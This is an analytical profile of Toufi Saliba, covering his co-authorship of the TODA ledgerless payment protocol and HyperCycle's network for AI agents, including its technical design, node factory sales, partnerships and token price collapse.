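# Toufi Saliba: from the TODA protocol to HyperCycle

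## What did Toufi Saliba do before HyperCycle?

Before HyperCycle, the technology entrepreneur Toufi Saliba co-wrote the TODA protocol, a set of rules that lets devices pass money and other digital property to each other without a bank or blockchain. He is now the chief executive of HyperCycle, which sells network software for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their owners with little supervision).

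Readers interested in the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) may know Saliba as an advocate of building it in a decentralized way. AGI usually means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. CoinDesk's *Toufi Saliba*, a 2024 speaker biography, describes the "internet of AI" as the most probable path to safer AGI. This is HyperCycle's name for a network on which AI agents with different owners find, pay and use each other. HyperCycle grew out of work with SingularityNET, a decentralized AI organisation that began in 2017 under the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

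Most of the public record of Saliba's career comes from Saliba himself, the companies involved or promotional media. Outside sources back up some of it, mainly from 2013 onward.

### Ledgers, hashes and double spending

Saliba's work on TODA starts from double spending, an old problem with digital money. Anyone can copy a file, so someone who holds a digital coin could pay two people with copies of it.

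The usual remedy is a ledger, a shared record of all transactions. A bank keeps its own ledger and refuses the second payment. Bitcoin, a blockchain, keeps one ledger on many computers, which check each new payment against it. In *ALGORAND*, the MIT cryptographer Silvio Micali defines a public ledger as a tamperproof sequence of data that everyone can read and add to.

A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a piece of data. If one letter of the data changes, the hash changes too, so anyone who kept the old hash can tell that the data has changed. Blockchains use hashes to tie each batch of transactions to the one before. In TODA, the recipient of a payment uses them to check who owns it without consulting a full ledger.

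### Education and early companies

Saliba has no documented degree. A promotional profile in Entrepreneur, *A Silicon Valley CEO Thinks Paraguay Could Become One of the Top...*, calls him a computer science drop-out but doesn't name a university.

Saliba says he first sold an AI company in 2002. He told Pandey in *Navigating the AI Revolution*, an interview on the technology site HackerNoon, that he was in his early twenties at the time. In 2025 he told Pandey in *How HyperCycle Is Building the Internet for AI* that he had been more or less fresh out of school. He did not name the company, the buyer or the price in either interview, and HackerNoon labels both with a notice of the author's vested interest, so the claim rests on his word alone.

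*TodaCorp Inc. And Algorand LLC Announce The First Decentralized Dual-Protocol Ledger* (2017), a press release from Algorand and Saliba's later company TodaCorp, credits him with startups and intellectual property that led to acquisitions by Google, HP and OpenText. It does not name the startups, and its wording leaves unclear whether the buyers acquired whole companies or only some technology.

Toufi Saliba's documented career begins with two firms that helped people find out what others know. Zonebourse, a French-language business database, lists a Toufic Saliba as chief executive and technology officer of Akatoo from 2006 to 2013, and as a founder of WhoKnows in 2007. He is almost certainly the same man. A 2013 WhoKnows press release quotes "Toufi Saliba founder and CEO", and FinSMEs' trade notice *WhoKnows Closes Series A Funding Round* (2013) gives him the same role. He signs the 2017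 TodaCorp release as Toufi, and its contact details include a LinkedIn address under "touficsaliba".

Akatoo ran an online platform for exchanging knowledge that, according to Zonebourse, used AI methods. The Zonebourse database is the only source for the company, but its entry is plausible because it lists William J. Halpenny as a co-founder of both Akatoo and WhoKnows, and the two businesses were similar. The founding date of WhoKnows is less certain, since the startup directory Gust lists it as June 2012, five years later than Zonebourse does.

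WhoKnows sold software to large employers. It built a profile of each employee's expertise automatically, so that someone stuck on a problem could find a colleague who had already solved it. In the 2013 release, WhoKnows claimed over 92 percent accuracy but did not explain how it had measured this. It also announced its first large round of venture funding, from PivotNorth Capital, the Citrix Startup Accelerator and individual investors.

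Saliba's biographies repeatedly say that his last startup "became" an Intel company, which is probably also a reference to WhoKnows. Intel Capital, the chipmaker's investment arm, invested in the firm in June 2014. But the announcement by WhoKnows (2014) describes an investment within the existing funding round, alongside the earlier backers, and does not mention a takeover. Chris Macomber was chief executive by then. A later biography on the website of Toda.Network, another of Saliba's companies, repeats the Intel claim but adds that it was "not yet an exit", which is more accurate.

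Saliba told Pandey in 2025 that his success rate as a founder was over 30 percent. The Toda.Network biography lists 15 startups, of which 11 failed and three succeeded, a rate of 20 percent. Counting the remaining startup as a success would raise the rate to 27 percent. The two statements may date from different years, and Saliba does not say what he counts as a success, so his figure is best read as a rough impression.

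### PrivacyShell and the naming of TODA

Saliba's next company was PrivacyShell. The startup directory Seedtable dates it to 2015 and has several overlapping entries for it, one naming Saliba as founder and another naming Dann Toliver, the programmer who later co-wrote TODA. In late 2017, Saliba told Telecom Review that PrivacyShell was a "startup factory" working with about 24 young firms to take them from the first idea to their first large round of venture funding. He is again the only source for the number.

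In the same interview, he said he wanted security experts to take up "crypto-economics", the use of small costs to make bad behaviour unprofitable. In his example, if each email cost one cent, an ordinary sender would hardly notice, but a spammer sending a million messages a second would owe $10,000 a second. In a blog post that May, he had argued that the whole global economy could run on connected smartphones, with no servers, central entity or government.

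Saliba told the story of TODA's name in 2024, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 259*. He said the protocol came out of an effort to let two devices communicate without a third party, and that he and his colleagues had not planned to write one. He had hired Toliver as chief technology officer and called him the rocket scientist in the house because he had worked for NASA. The project needed a placeholder name, and the initials T and D, for Toufi and Dann, were taken, so Saliba expanded them to TODA. Israeli colleagues asked what was behind the word, which is Hebrew for "thank you", and the name stuck. Saliba also gave a Japanese physicist named Toda as one of several reasons for keeping it. He appears to be the only person who has told this story publicly.

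The authorship of TODA is much better supported. A summary of the protocol on the code-sharing site GitHub lists Saliba and Toliver, with a contact address at PrivacyShell. *TDN Origins and 2021 roadmap*, from TODAQ, a separate company that builds on the protocol, calls them the primary co-authors and dates their first design to early 2016. TODAQ says that after another year of research, the first working software ran in Toronto in the spring of 2017 and completed a first transaction. Entrepreneur calls Saliba "the author" of TODA, but Saliba himself also credits Toliver elsewhere.

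### Toda Algorand and Silvio Micali

By mid-2017 the protocol had its own company, TodaCorp, in Palo Alto. In a press release, the company listed four founders: Saliba, Toliver, former McAfee co-president Todd Gebhart and former Wikimedia chief executive Lila Tretikov. It also said it had been self-funded so far.

That release, dated 27 July 2017, announced a joint venture with Algorand, the blockchain company founded by Micali, who has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The venture planned to combine Algorand's ledger with TODA's ledgerless payments in one product. Enterprise Times (2017) reported the announcement a few days later, and a video blurb from Telecom Review TV that year introduced Saliba as chief executive of Toda Algorand.

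Saliba has since described Micali as his partner in the venture, and Micali's own statements confirm the partnership. The release quotes Micali on the value of secure transactions at almost no cost. The stronger evidence is that he brought up the collaboration with a journalist when Algorand raised its first $4 million in February 2018. Xconomy's *MIT's Micali Talks Algorand, Bitcoin & Society's "Honest Majority"* reports that Algorand was working with TodaCorp on a system for providing loans in developing countries. The article is about Algorand's own plans and mentions this work in a single sentence in parentheses, so it looks to have been a side project for Micali.

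The joint platform was "designed" for over three million transactions per second and four billion users, but neither partner had anything close to that running. SiliconANGLE (2018) described Algorand's blockchain as still at an early stage, and TODA's first working software was only a few months old at the time of the announcement. Toda.Network's website later gave a rule of thumb of one transaction per second for every 780 users. At that rate, three million per second would take about 2.3 billion users. The figure was a projection for a network on the scale of the whole internet, yet by the end of 2017 Telecom Review was describing TODA as "attaining" it.

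Toda Algorand Corp became Toda.Network Corp in 2018, and Micali is no longer involved with TODA, according to Toda.Network's website. Saliba told Rutt that the two had decided to go different ways. The name change probably explains why Seedtable dates Toda.Network to 2017. None of these accounts mentions a product the two companies finished together.

### Toda.Network, TODAQ and the other users

Toda.Network's business was to spread the TODA protocol through joint ventures with companies that wanted to build on it. It charged nothing for the protocol's use. One of the first joint ventures was with YouBase, which let people control their own health and personal data. According to Toda.Network's announcement (2018), investors funded the venture during a demonstration day that May, where 11 companies showed products built on TODA. One of YouBase's pilot partners had 50,000 users, and YouBase's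 chief executive hoped to have a million on the platform within a year, but there is no record of whether it reached that number.

The company's website lists several firms as having put the first version of the protocol into production, including TODAQ, Land32, Earth64 and YouBase. The list is weaker evidence of outside demand than it looks, because YouBase was a joint-venture partner and Saliba told Pandey that he had co-authored Earth64. The only evidence that Land32 used the protocol is the company's own listing.

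TODAQ is the exception, with its own leadership and published history. Hassan Khan, a former McKinsey consultant who had also run a lending company, co-founded it and has been its chief executive since April 2017, according to The Org's *Hassan Khan*. Foundry's conference biography, *Hassan Khan*, gives the same role.

In one of TODAQ's small early experiments, in the spring of 2018, several people used a prototype phone app to pay for manicures at a Toronto shop with TDN, a digital token that runs on TODA. One of them paid from an aeroplane over Asia, and the payment settled in under a minute. Larger trials followed in 2019, including one that tracked oil and gas goods between Europe and the Middle East, and then a waste-management project in Saudi Arabia. These accounts come from TODAQ itself, but Saliba did not run the company, and they are the best evidence that other people found a use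 for the protocol.

The 2017 release promised a system with no miners, databases or server, but TODAQ's first commercial service, finished in the summer of 2019, was centralized. Customers had to connect to TODAQ's platform and could not prove ownership of their assets outside it. When the company started working on decentralizing TODA in early 2020, it did not know whether this "could even be achieved", according to TODAQ's *Five years & thousands of R&D hours later...the TODA Protocol achieves decentralisation*.

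Saliba's side may have had a more decentralized version running in the meantime, since Toda.Network and TODAQ were separate companies. But TODAQ was the first venture to build on the protocol, and in 2020 it still treated the central promise of 2017 as an unsolved research problem. Its engineers worked on the problem with researchers from Cambridge and University College London. In 2021 TODAQ announced that it had a working decentralized design and that the first product to use it would ship that autumn.

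## How does the TODA protocol let machines pay each other?

In *Toufi Saliba on a Peer-to-Peer Network for AI Agents*, a September 2024 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Saliba explained TODA through a trade between two computer programs. Agent A has a page of Italian, and agent B translates Italian into English. They have different owners and no history with each other. A may never pay if B translates first, and B may keep the money without translating if A pays first.

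People who pay each other usually rely on a third party, such as a bank or a blockchain. Saliba objects that a third party is too slow and too expensive for such small trades between machines. He said an agent moves on if it gets no response within 100 milliseconds, while a round trip to a payment company such as Visa takes more than 200. He put the price of a translated page at about 0.01 cent, which is less than it costs a card network or a ledger to process one payment. The host, Jim Rutt, thought a card payment costs at least 25 cents.

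Saliba's argument about cost is stronger than his argument about delay. A signal in optical fibre takes about 200 milliseconds to reach the opposite side of the planet and return, so his figure fits a payment company at the greatest possible distance. A nearby server could answer much sooner, and two agents on opposite sides of the world would face the same delay when communicating directly. But a 25-cent fee is 2,500 times the price of the page, and a faster connection would not reduce it.

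### How a file changes hands

In TODA, a digital asset is a file with a unique number and one owner at a time. Robert Moir, an applied mathematician at HyperCycle, told DL News that each asset carries its own ledger, which the owner shows only to the other party in a transaction. He contrasted this with the Lightning Network, a system for small Bitcoin payments in which users set up payment channels in advance and later settle on the blockchain.

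*Rigging Specifications* (Coward, Toliver and colleagues, 2023), the technical standard behind TODA files, acknowledges that a file's own history can't prevent double spending, because the owner could show it to two people. A new version of a file is valid only with the owner's signature, but nothing in the signature stops the owner from signing two versions.

TODA therefore adds one piece of shared information, a global hash. Whoever completes a transfer sends a hash of it to the network. The network's devices join these hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until only the global hash is left. To prove later that a transfer was included, its owner needs only the other hash in the pair at each step, about 20 hashes for a million transfers. The devices that combine the hashes don't see the payments themselves.

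Every device keeps the full series of global hashes. Each hash adds 32 characters, and Saliba said that a new one arrives every 10 to 15 seconds. Toda.Network's website gives a rate of one a minute. That may be for an earlier version of the protocol, since the site also says that HyperCycle is building version 3. Even at one hash every 10 seconds, the series would grow by only about 100 megabytes a year.

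The translation would then go like this:

1. A has a file worth 0.01 cent. It sends B the request, the file's history and a signature that transfers the file to B on condition that B does the work. Saliba puts the size of the file with its proofs at under 63 kilobytes.
2. B checks the history against the global hashes it already has. If they match, A owned the file as of the latest one.
3. B translates the page and returns it with proof of the work.
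4. B sends a hash of the transfer to the network, which combines it with everyone else's.
5. Some 10 to 15 seconds later, the new global hash reaches the other devices. B can now prove to any of them that it owns the file, and can spend the 0.01 cent.

The first three steps involve only A and B. Saliba estimated that their two devices do about 99 percent of the computing, which is why a payment can cost so little.

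The third step is difficult because the quality of a translation is partly a matter of judgement, so a computer can't check it as easily as the answer to a sum. In explaining this step, Saliba gave no test for telling a good translation from gibberish and did not say what happens if A denies having received it. The signature protects B from a dishonest buyer only if someone or something can fairly decide whether A received an acceptable translation.

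The steps do not require A and B to be AI agents. Saliba said that HyperCycle deliberately blocks payments between people because banks and blockchain companies had treated them as a threat. A file on its network can move on only after a computer has done work that a person or a simple machine could not. The restriction is a business decision rather than a limit of the protocol, since customers in Toronto had already used TODA to pay for manicures.

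### Paying two agents with the same file

Suppose A signs the same file over to B and to a second translator, C, a few milliseconds apart. B and C each check the file against the latest global hash, which is older than either transfer, so both find that A is the owner.

Once the next global hash forms, at most one of them can own the file. *Simple Rigs Hold Fast* (Coward and Toliver, 2022) proves this for TODA files in general. It treats a file as a chain of versions, each containing the hash of the one before. Each version that is ready for transfer also points to an entry on a second chain that everyone trusts. In HyperCycle, the series of global hashes would be that second chain.

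The next valid version of the file is the first one that the trusted chain records after that entry. A single entry can record only one successor for each version. If B and C both claim to hold a valid successor, both claims must lead back to the same first record, so either they hold the same version or one of them is wrong.

The proof assumes that the trusted chain itself has no conflicting versions. If half of the devices had one global hash and half had another, B and C could each prove ownership to a different half. According to Toda.Network's website, a hash is final unless the entire network is malicious, which is a very strong claim. The same page also concedes that every system can be attacked, and gives a more believable standard, that an attack on TODA should cost far more than it gains unless the values on the network become artificially inflated. Whether that holds depends on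 how much money the network carries.

The "recorded first" rule also makes proofs longer. The owner has to show that no global hash since the file's last transfer recorded a different transfer. At one hash every 10 seconds, the owner of a file that sits unused for a day has to account for 8,640 hashes. Within 63 kilobytes, that leaves about seven bytes for each, which is shorter than a hash. If HyperCycle follows this design and Saliba's figures are right, it must have some way of shortening the proof.

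The bigger difficulty is that C may translate the page before the next hash appears, then get nothing because the trusted chain records the transfer to B instead. C can't see that transfer, and the mathematical guarantee begins only when the chain records one of the two. Saliba told Rutt that two devices can't use the same file in the same block of time, and that a receiver can check this at once. But his own rule that B must wait for the next hash before spending the money suggests that the guarantee isn't immediate. He did not explain what would warn C before the next hash appears.

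TODAQ's 2019 report *Security Mechanisms for Protection Against Double-Spending* may not apply to HyperCycle's version of the protocol, because it came out two years before TODAQ announced a working decentralized version. A research catalogue lists the report as Open Measure's *TODAQ Finance, 2019*.

C could protect itself by waiting 10 to 15 seconds before starting work. But Saliba said a payment on a ledger-based blockchain takes about 10 seconds, so a cautious TODA user would wait at least as long as someone using such a blockchain. TODAQ's *Achieving verifiable authenticity and transparency of underlying assets* describes the same two stages in a purchase of graphite from a company called Gratomic, where confirmation takes a second and final settlement takes up to a minute. That trade ran through TODAQ's hosted service, so it did depend on a company's servers.

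The other choice is to accept the risk. Losing 0.01 cent hardly matters, but A could send the same file to thousands of agents at once and get thousands of pages for the price of one. A reputation system might discourage this, and CryptoSlate lists one from SingularityNET as part of HyperCycle's design. It would work less well on agents whose owners can replace a bad name with a new one, and Saliba expects many devices to be anonymous or pseudonymous. TODA's advantage over a blockchain is therefore mainly its low cost, and instant payment is safe only where the receiver can afford to lose the money.

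### The dollars behind the payments

Saliba describes HYPC, HyperCycle's token, as a container for money and compares it to an armoured truck. Someone could hand over the truck itself as payment, but its purpose is to carry the cash inside. He expects most of the money HYPC carries to be USDC, a digital token that the company Circle issues and redeems for US dollars.

On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt doubted that HYPC is only a container. He argued that if agents accept it in exchange for services, it works like the old paper money that people could redeem for silver. Saliba granted that the comparison could work but maintained that there is no HYPC money. Since people can buy HYPC on Ethereum, the truck in Saliba's analogy has its own market price.

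Rutt also asked who holds the dollars, since hashes are no use to someone who can't get at the money. Saliba first replied that the hashes prove who owns the dollars. Rutt pressed him on custody and asked what stops someone from depositing 10 USDC, spending part of it, and then withdrawing all 10. Saliba eventually answered that a smart contract, a program that runs on Ethereum, controls the deposits. Someone who deposits 10 USDC and spends one can withdraw only nine, and the recipient can withdraw the other one. He said the contract keeps count so that total withdrawals can't exceed total deposits.

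The contract has to check who owns what on the TODA side, not just keep count of the total. Otherwise, if it also holds other people's deposits, a dishonest user could spend one USDC and still withdraw all 10, and the total would look fine until the last person tried to cash out. To check ownership, the contract needs reliable global hashes from outside Ethereum. Saliba said that owners bring their proof back with them, but he didn't say how the contract checks it. The danger extends beyond HyperCycle. *The Double Spending Dilemma*, by Mukherjee, Olivieri and colleagues, discusses connections between blockchains as an emerging source of double-spending risk.

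Crossing between Ethereum and HyperCycle costs one to two dollars each way, according to Saliba. B earns that much by translating 10,000 to 20,000 pages. B would have to translate one to two million pages for the exit fee to be only 1 percent of the withdrawal. Saliba said this is why most people let money build up in their nodes before they cash out.

Ethereum's fees also rise and fall with demand. Etherscan, a site that lists Ethereum transactions, shows 25 calls to another HyperCycle contract between July and October 2024. At the October price of Ethereum's currency, each cost from under a dollar to about $28. That contract manages revenue sharing, so its fees are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a crossing can cost more than two dollars. Ethereum was still the starting point in July 2025, after the interview, when HyperCycle recommended on its *Articles* page that new users begin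 by converting HYPC from Ethereum to the company's own network.

The claim that TODA needs no third party is therefore fair for the transfer from A to B, as long as the devices that form the global hash don't count as one. But the dollars still depend on Ethereum, the smart contract and Circle. Saliba acknowledged part of this when he told Rutt that some institution always has to honour a dollar, whereas Bitcoin has no such institution behind it. He hopes the money will mostly stay inside the network, where agents can spend it on each other's services without paying to cross. But the people who run the agents pay for hardware and electricity in ordinary money, so at least some will need to cash out.

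### Security reviews and documentation

Saliba told Rutt that auditors had examined the smart contract twice. One audit, which HyperCycle commissioned from the security firm Hacken, is public as *Smart Contract Code Review and Security Analysis Report for Hypercycle* (2023). In its first review, on 11 May 2023, Hacken found 16 problems, one of them critical. When a user withdrew one deposit from a crowdfunding pool, the contract could delete the record of a different deposit, which locked the funds. HyperCycle's programmers fixed or explained all 16 problems within three weeks, and Hacken gave the final code 10 out of 10.

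Hacken's audit covers contracts that let users pool HYPC and swap it for a second token, CHYPC, and back, so it doesn't answer Rutt's question about custody. In its code on Etherscan, HyperCycle describes CHYPC as "containerized HyPC", which its holder can link to a licence for a node. Saliba used the name CHYPC for the bridge that carries USDC in and out, but neither Hacken's overview nor HyperCycle's explanation mentions dollar deposits. Hacken also notes that the CHYPC contract has an owner who can create new tokens, which fits poorly with Saliba's description of it as fully decentralized.

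There appears to be no public, independent test of TODA's speed or its resistance to double spending. The white paper offers little help for running one. Saliba and Toliver call it a summary that gives recommendations rather than definitive implementation details, and they ask readers to get in touch for the appendices. Saliba referred Rutt to a separate HyperCycle white paper for how the network combines its hashes.

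TODAQ has published much more, including the proof, the technical standard and *TODA Files*, an open-source library with a program that checks whether a file's history is valid. Outside programmers can therefore test that part themselves. Moir is among the contributors to the 2023 standard, which suggests that HyperCycle's version draws on the same work. But the library checks a file against a trusted chain that already exists, while HyperCycle has the harder task of getting thousands of strangers' devices to agree on such a chain every 10 to 15 seconds.

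## How did HyperCycle begin, and what has it done under Saliba?

HyperCycle began as an answer to a problem at SingularityNET. Goertzel wanted many AI programs to work together on a decentralized network, but he thought blockchains first needed serious improvement. He and Saliba discussed the idea at an AGI conference in 2021, according to Multizone's *How to Power the Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, a reposted profile of the company. On The Jim Rutt Show, Saliba said that the 500 or so computer scientists in the room all thought fast payments without a third party were impossible, and that this was why he was invited to lead the project. He is the only source for these claims.

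SingularityNET announced the plan in a press release that Coinspeaker published as *SingularityNET Launches Development of New, Ledgerless Cardano Sidechain Specialized for Decentralized AI* (2022). HyperCycle would be a sidechain of Cardano, a large blockchain. It would process detailed transactions itself and report only summaries to Cardano, making each transaction cheaper. The design combined TODA with SingularityNET's "proof of reputation", in which computers with a good record confirm transactions. Saliba would lead the project with Goertzel and engineers from both organisations.

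Goertzel presented the plan that February at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. Security MEA's *SingularityNET announced Hypercycle initiative at LEAP 2022* (2022) adds that developers would get tools for writing contracts in fields such as finance and medicine. The tools would be based on MeTTa, a programming framework from Goertzel's OpenCog Hyperon project.

According to Multizone, the company dates from October 2022. By the time it launched its network to the public in May 2023, it had moved away from the Cardano design. Defiance Media's *May 9th… The Hypercycle Launch NEWS…* (2023) presented HyperCycle as a project of the SingularityNET family but compared it to Cardano and Ethereum as if it were an alternative to them. HyperCycle later sold its token and licences on Ethereum, and there is no sign that anyone finished the Cardano sidechain. Saliba says regular operation began in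 October 2023.

He told Rutt in September 2024 that SingularityNET and HyperCycle did completely different jobs. He said SingularityNET worked on the AI and its operating system, while HyperCycle supplied only the network. He compared today's AI agents to office workers in the 1990s who could reach colleagues over a company intranet but had no internet. He likened SingularityNET to a clever employee at McKinsey or a staff directory at JPMorgan, and HyperCycle to the internet connection that lets the two firms' staff consult each other.

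### Node factories and their price

HyperCycle sells the right to connect a computer to its network. Its *Developer Build Guide* describes a node as a machine, usually running Linux, that can hold a licence and one or more "AI machines", the programs that do the work. A separate "transaction machine" handles payments. It can use TODA, but Saliba said it could also run Bitcoin's Lightning Network or even Visa, so the network could in principle operate without the protocol he co-wrote.

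In September 2024 Saliba quoted $160 for a single licence. Buyers could get 512 for $46,000, or about $90 each. To turn a licence into a node factory, the owner had to pair it with 1,024 HYPC tokens, which brought the total to about $1,000. Most of that cost was the tokens, at more than 80 cents each.

A node factory starts with one node and can grow to 1,024. HyperCycle's *Articles* page describes this growth as "staged unlocks" that depend on performance. Saliba compares it to buying a Starbucks franchise with the right to open 1,024 shops. The owner earns income from each shop and also keeps any rise in the value of the business, which Saliba believes most owners overlook.

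He also told Rutt that if each node earned $10 a month, a full node factory would bring in about $10,000 a month. He expected it to take five to ten years to reach that level. At 0.01 cent a page, a translation node would have to process 100,000 pages a month to earn its $10, which is plausible for a popular service. But Saliba said HyperCycle had sold over 500,000 node factories. For all of them to earn $10,000 a month, customers would have to spend about $61 billion a year on the network. He expects AI to make 90 percent of all future transactions, but he didn't estimate how much of that spending would go through HyperCycle.

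His best example of a successful node also depends on the owner's translation program, which HyperCycle doesn't sell. In his example, the program is so accurate that other agents keep hiring it, and the node's value rises from $100,000 to $100 million as copies spread to 1,000 locations. Most of that value comes from the translation program. Someone who buys a node factory without a useful AI service has to find one to run, or hope to sell the factory for more than it cost. HyperCycle nevertheless offers node factories to "entrepreneurs" on its home page and tells them they need no technical experience.

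### Licences sold and nodes at work

The sales figures Saliba gave rose quickly in 2024. In February he told Pandey, in *Toufi Saliba the Architect Behind HyperCycle's Decentralized Network of AI*, that the company had sold more than 300,000 software licences. Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site, reported 347,000 nodes around the same time. The latest figure comes from a press release by the Decentralized AI Society (2025), an industry group that HyperCycle belongs to.

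| Date | Reported figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | More than 300,000 licences | Saliba, to Pandey |
| Early 2024 | 347,000 nodes | Cointelegraph |
| September 2024 | Over 500,000 node factories | Saliba, on The Jim Rutt Show |
| May 2025 | Over 600,000 licences | Decentralized AI Society |

These sources probably all count licences, despite the different names. If HyperCycle had sold 500,000 complete node factories at $1,000 each, buyers would have spent $500 million. The same number of licences at $90 to $160 each would have cost $45 million to $80 million. Saliba said that revenue had paid for investments in 21 companies, but HyperCycle has not published accounts showing how much it earned.

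The supply of HYPC suggests the same thing. Half a million node factories would need 512 million tokens. In November 2026, CoinMarketCap's *HyperCycle price* listed a total supply of 2.14 billion, with 155 million in circulation, enough for about 151,000 factories. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the site may leave out tokens that owners have already paired with licences. But the shortfall would also be consistent with many people buying a licence and never completing the factory.

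It is harder still to tell how many licences are in use. Saliba told Rutt that most people who buy nodes are "lazy" and don't want to run them, so people who know how to run them are in high demand. Working nodes send out a regular signal, or heartbeat, to show that they are on, but even a reliable count of heartbeats wouldn't show how many nodes had paying customers.

There is better evidence that nodes can work at all. Saliba said that participants in HyperCycle's hackathons, who had never heard of the company, were running their own nodes within three days. So beginners can apparently set one up, but a hackathon doesn't test whether strangers will pay for a node's services.

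HyperCycle's claims about business customers are difficult to check. The May 2025 release says HyperCycle has more than 4,000 business clients. Four months later, Khaleej Times' *Hypercycle International relocates headquarters to Abu Dhabi* (2025) said that over 1,000 companies were using its products. Both numbers could be right if most registered clients had not yet used the products. Khaleej Times also mentions a client whose HyperCycle-powered application serves more than 65 million people. This would be the strongest evidence of real use, but the article doesn't name the client or the application, or explain what HyperCycle's software does there. The article ends with a link to the company's website and reads like text that HyperCycle supplied.

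One named customer is the Decentralized AI Society, which announced in May 2025 that it would run a "masternode", a version of HyperCycle's new advanced node factory enclosure (ANFE), and use the fees to fund its work. CETI AI, a computing company that belongs to the society, would host it. The society hoped for a growing source of income but gave no figure for fees already earned. The deal came about through HyperCycle's membership contribution to the society, so it is little guide to what an ordinary customer would pay.

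There is no public record of how many paid jobs HyperCycle's nodes complete or how much money passes between them. The company should be able to supply one, since according to its developer guide the network meters all access to the AI machines.

### The split with SingularityNET

HyperCycle split in two on 11 November 2024, less than two months after Saliba described SingularityNET as very complementary to it. *HyperCycle Announces Strategic Split into Two Distinct Operations* (Pandey, 2024) gives the fullest account. It is a business-blogging piece with the same vested-interest notice as Pandey's interviews with Saliba, so it is best read as the company's own version of events.

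The TODA team kept HyperCycle, and the SingularityNET team took a new operation called MettaCycle. HyperCycle called the separation a "non-contentious fork". The two teams disagreed on three matters.

- **Source code.** HyperCycle would combine open and closed software. MettaCycle would make all of its code open.
- **Large technology companies.** HyperCycle wanted to connect centralized and decentralized systems and sought customers such as Microsoft, Meta and Google. MettaCycle would work only on decentralized networks.
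- **Token trading.** HyperCycle would limit its token to running nodes and keep it mainly on decentralized exchanges, where people trade through software without a company in the middle, to discourage speculation. MettaCycle would also list its token on centralized exchanges, as most cryptocurrency projects do.

Saliba's interview with Rutt gives some background to the second disagreement. He said that he and Goertzel used to see the big centralized companies as the enemy, but that he no longer did. He now thought of Microsoft as 160,000 nodes and Facebook as 180,000, though it isn't clear whether he meant existing nodes or potential ones. He wanted to bring the companies in by helping them make more money. He also said, without offering evidence, that any Microsoft partner was likely to have a HyperCycle node.

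His position has a practical advantage, since most popular AI services belong to large companies and a network without them would have less to offer. But it also makes HyperCycle harder to distinguish from an ordinary software supplier. After the split, its income was to come from software sales, licences and royalties, with no fee on transactions. In DefiLlama's *A conversation with Dr. Robert Moir, Chief science officer at HyperCycle*, Moir said the company didn't really see itself as part of the cryptocurrency world. It would still use blockchains for specific jobs, such as recording who owns a node factory licence.

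The two sides promised to keep their networks compatible, comparing them to Apple's and Google's phone systems, whose users can still call each other. MettaCycle was to give HYPC holders a new token, METC, although only "vested" investors would qualify. HyperCycle had not yet decided how many METC each holder would get, or when.

HyperCycle continued under Saliba, while MettaCycle seems to have left little public trace since the announcement. There is no sign that HYPC holders received their METC, or that the two networks ever exchanged any work. Goertzel presumably went with the SingularityNET team, which he leads, but the announcement doesn't name him or say whether he kept a stake in HyperCycle. CoinMarketCap still lists him as a founder alongside Saliba, but the 2025 articles about the moves to Abu Dhabi and Seoul don't mention him.

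### Abu Dhabi and Seoul

HyperCycle moved its headquarters from the United States to Abu Dhabi in September 2025. According to Khaleej Times, HyperCycle announced the move at a ceremony in the Emirates Palace hotel, attended by several Emirati investors who had bought stakes. Wesam Jounaid, its executive director, said HyperCycle chose Abu Dhabi because local organisations were interested in its technology.

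The same article values the company at over $2.5 billion "according to its 2024 financial results". This is an odd basis, because a private company's accounts record its income and assets, while its market value usually comes from the price investors pay for shares. The article doesn't give that price or the size of the Emirati stakes, so readers can't check the valuation.

Six weeks later, HyperCycle announced a joint venture with South Korean investors led by a company called Addeep. GulfTech News' *HyperCycle and South Korean Consortium Launch $1.1 Billion Joint Venture* (2025) describes a ceremony at the National Assembly in Seoul with senior representatives of both governments present. The article is as promotional as a press release. It does, however, break down the $1.1 billion:

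| Contribution | Stated value |
|---|---|
| Cash from the Korean investor consortium | $200 million |
| Cash from Addeep | $25 million |
| Cash from HyperCycle | $25 million |
| 170,000 node factories from HyperCycle | $850 million |

HyperCycle's own product, valued at $5,000 per node factory, therefore makes up more than three quarters of the total. A year earlier, Saliba had quoted Rutt a price of about $1,000. At that price, the 170,000 factories would be worth $170 million and the whole venture $420 million.

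The product may have improved in the meantime. In May 2025, HyperCycle gave owners of existing node factories a short period to adopt the ANFE version, which runs on a second blockchain called Base and came with a promised series of software upgrades. But GulfTech News doesn't mention ANFEs or explain how the partners arrived at $5,000. It calls the node factories a "revenue-generating foundation" without stating their revenue.

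At $5,000 each, the 500,000 node factories that Saliba said HyperCycle had sold by September 2024 would be worth $2.5 billion, the same as the company's stated valuation. This may be a coincidence, but if HyperCycle did calculate its valuation this way, it counted goods that its customers already owned.

The cash would be the more meaningful part of the deal, because the Korean investors would be risking $225 million of their own money. The ten-year plan includes a 20-megawatt data centre, training programmes and a $200 million fund to encourage large companies to adopt node factories. If the fund comes out of the $250 million in cash, only $50 million would be left for everything else, and much of the investors' money would go towards finding customers for HyperCycle's product. There appears to be no public report that any of the partners has paid.

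### HyperCycle and its token in 2026

HyperCycle was still selling node factories in early 2026. It opened an online shop for ANFE bundles in January, and in February it published a guide to how one node becomes 1,024. The Korean announcement of October 2025 appears to be the latest article to name Saliba as chief executive, and there has been no news of a successor.

The price of HYPC has collapsed since its peak of $1.29 in May 2023, around the time of the token's launch. FXEmpire's *HyperCycle* page shows it at about 0.8 cents on 10 May 2026, and by 22 November CoinMarketCap had it at 0.2 cents, its lowest price ever. All the tokens in circulation were then worth about $323,000. CoinMarketCap recorded no trading in the previous 24 hours, although the price had moved by nearly 10 percent in that time, so the site may have missed some small trades.

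The 1,024 HYPC tokens needed for a node factory now cost about $2, down from more than $800 at the price Saliba quoted in 2024. Anyone who bought a factory for $1,000 that year spent most of it on tokens that have since lost nearly all their value. The lower price helps new buyers, and Saliba could fairly point out that a container for dollars doesn't need to be expensive. But a rush of AI companies joining the network would probably have raised the price, because every new factory needs these tokens.

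The low price also makes the Korean valuation harder to defend. All the tokens for 170,000 node factories would cost about $363,000 at the November price. Adding licences at $160 each brings the total to less than $28 million, about 3 percent of the $850 million in the agreement. HyperCycle may charge more for a licence now, and the token was worth more in October 2025 if it was already falling towards its 2026 prices. But the licences would have to cost almost $5,000 each for the total to reach $850 million.

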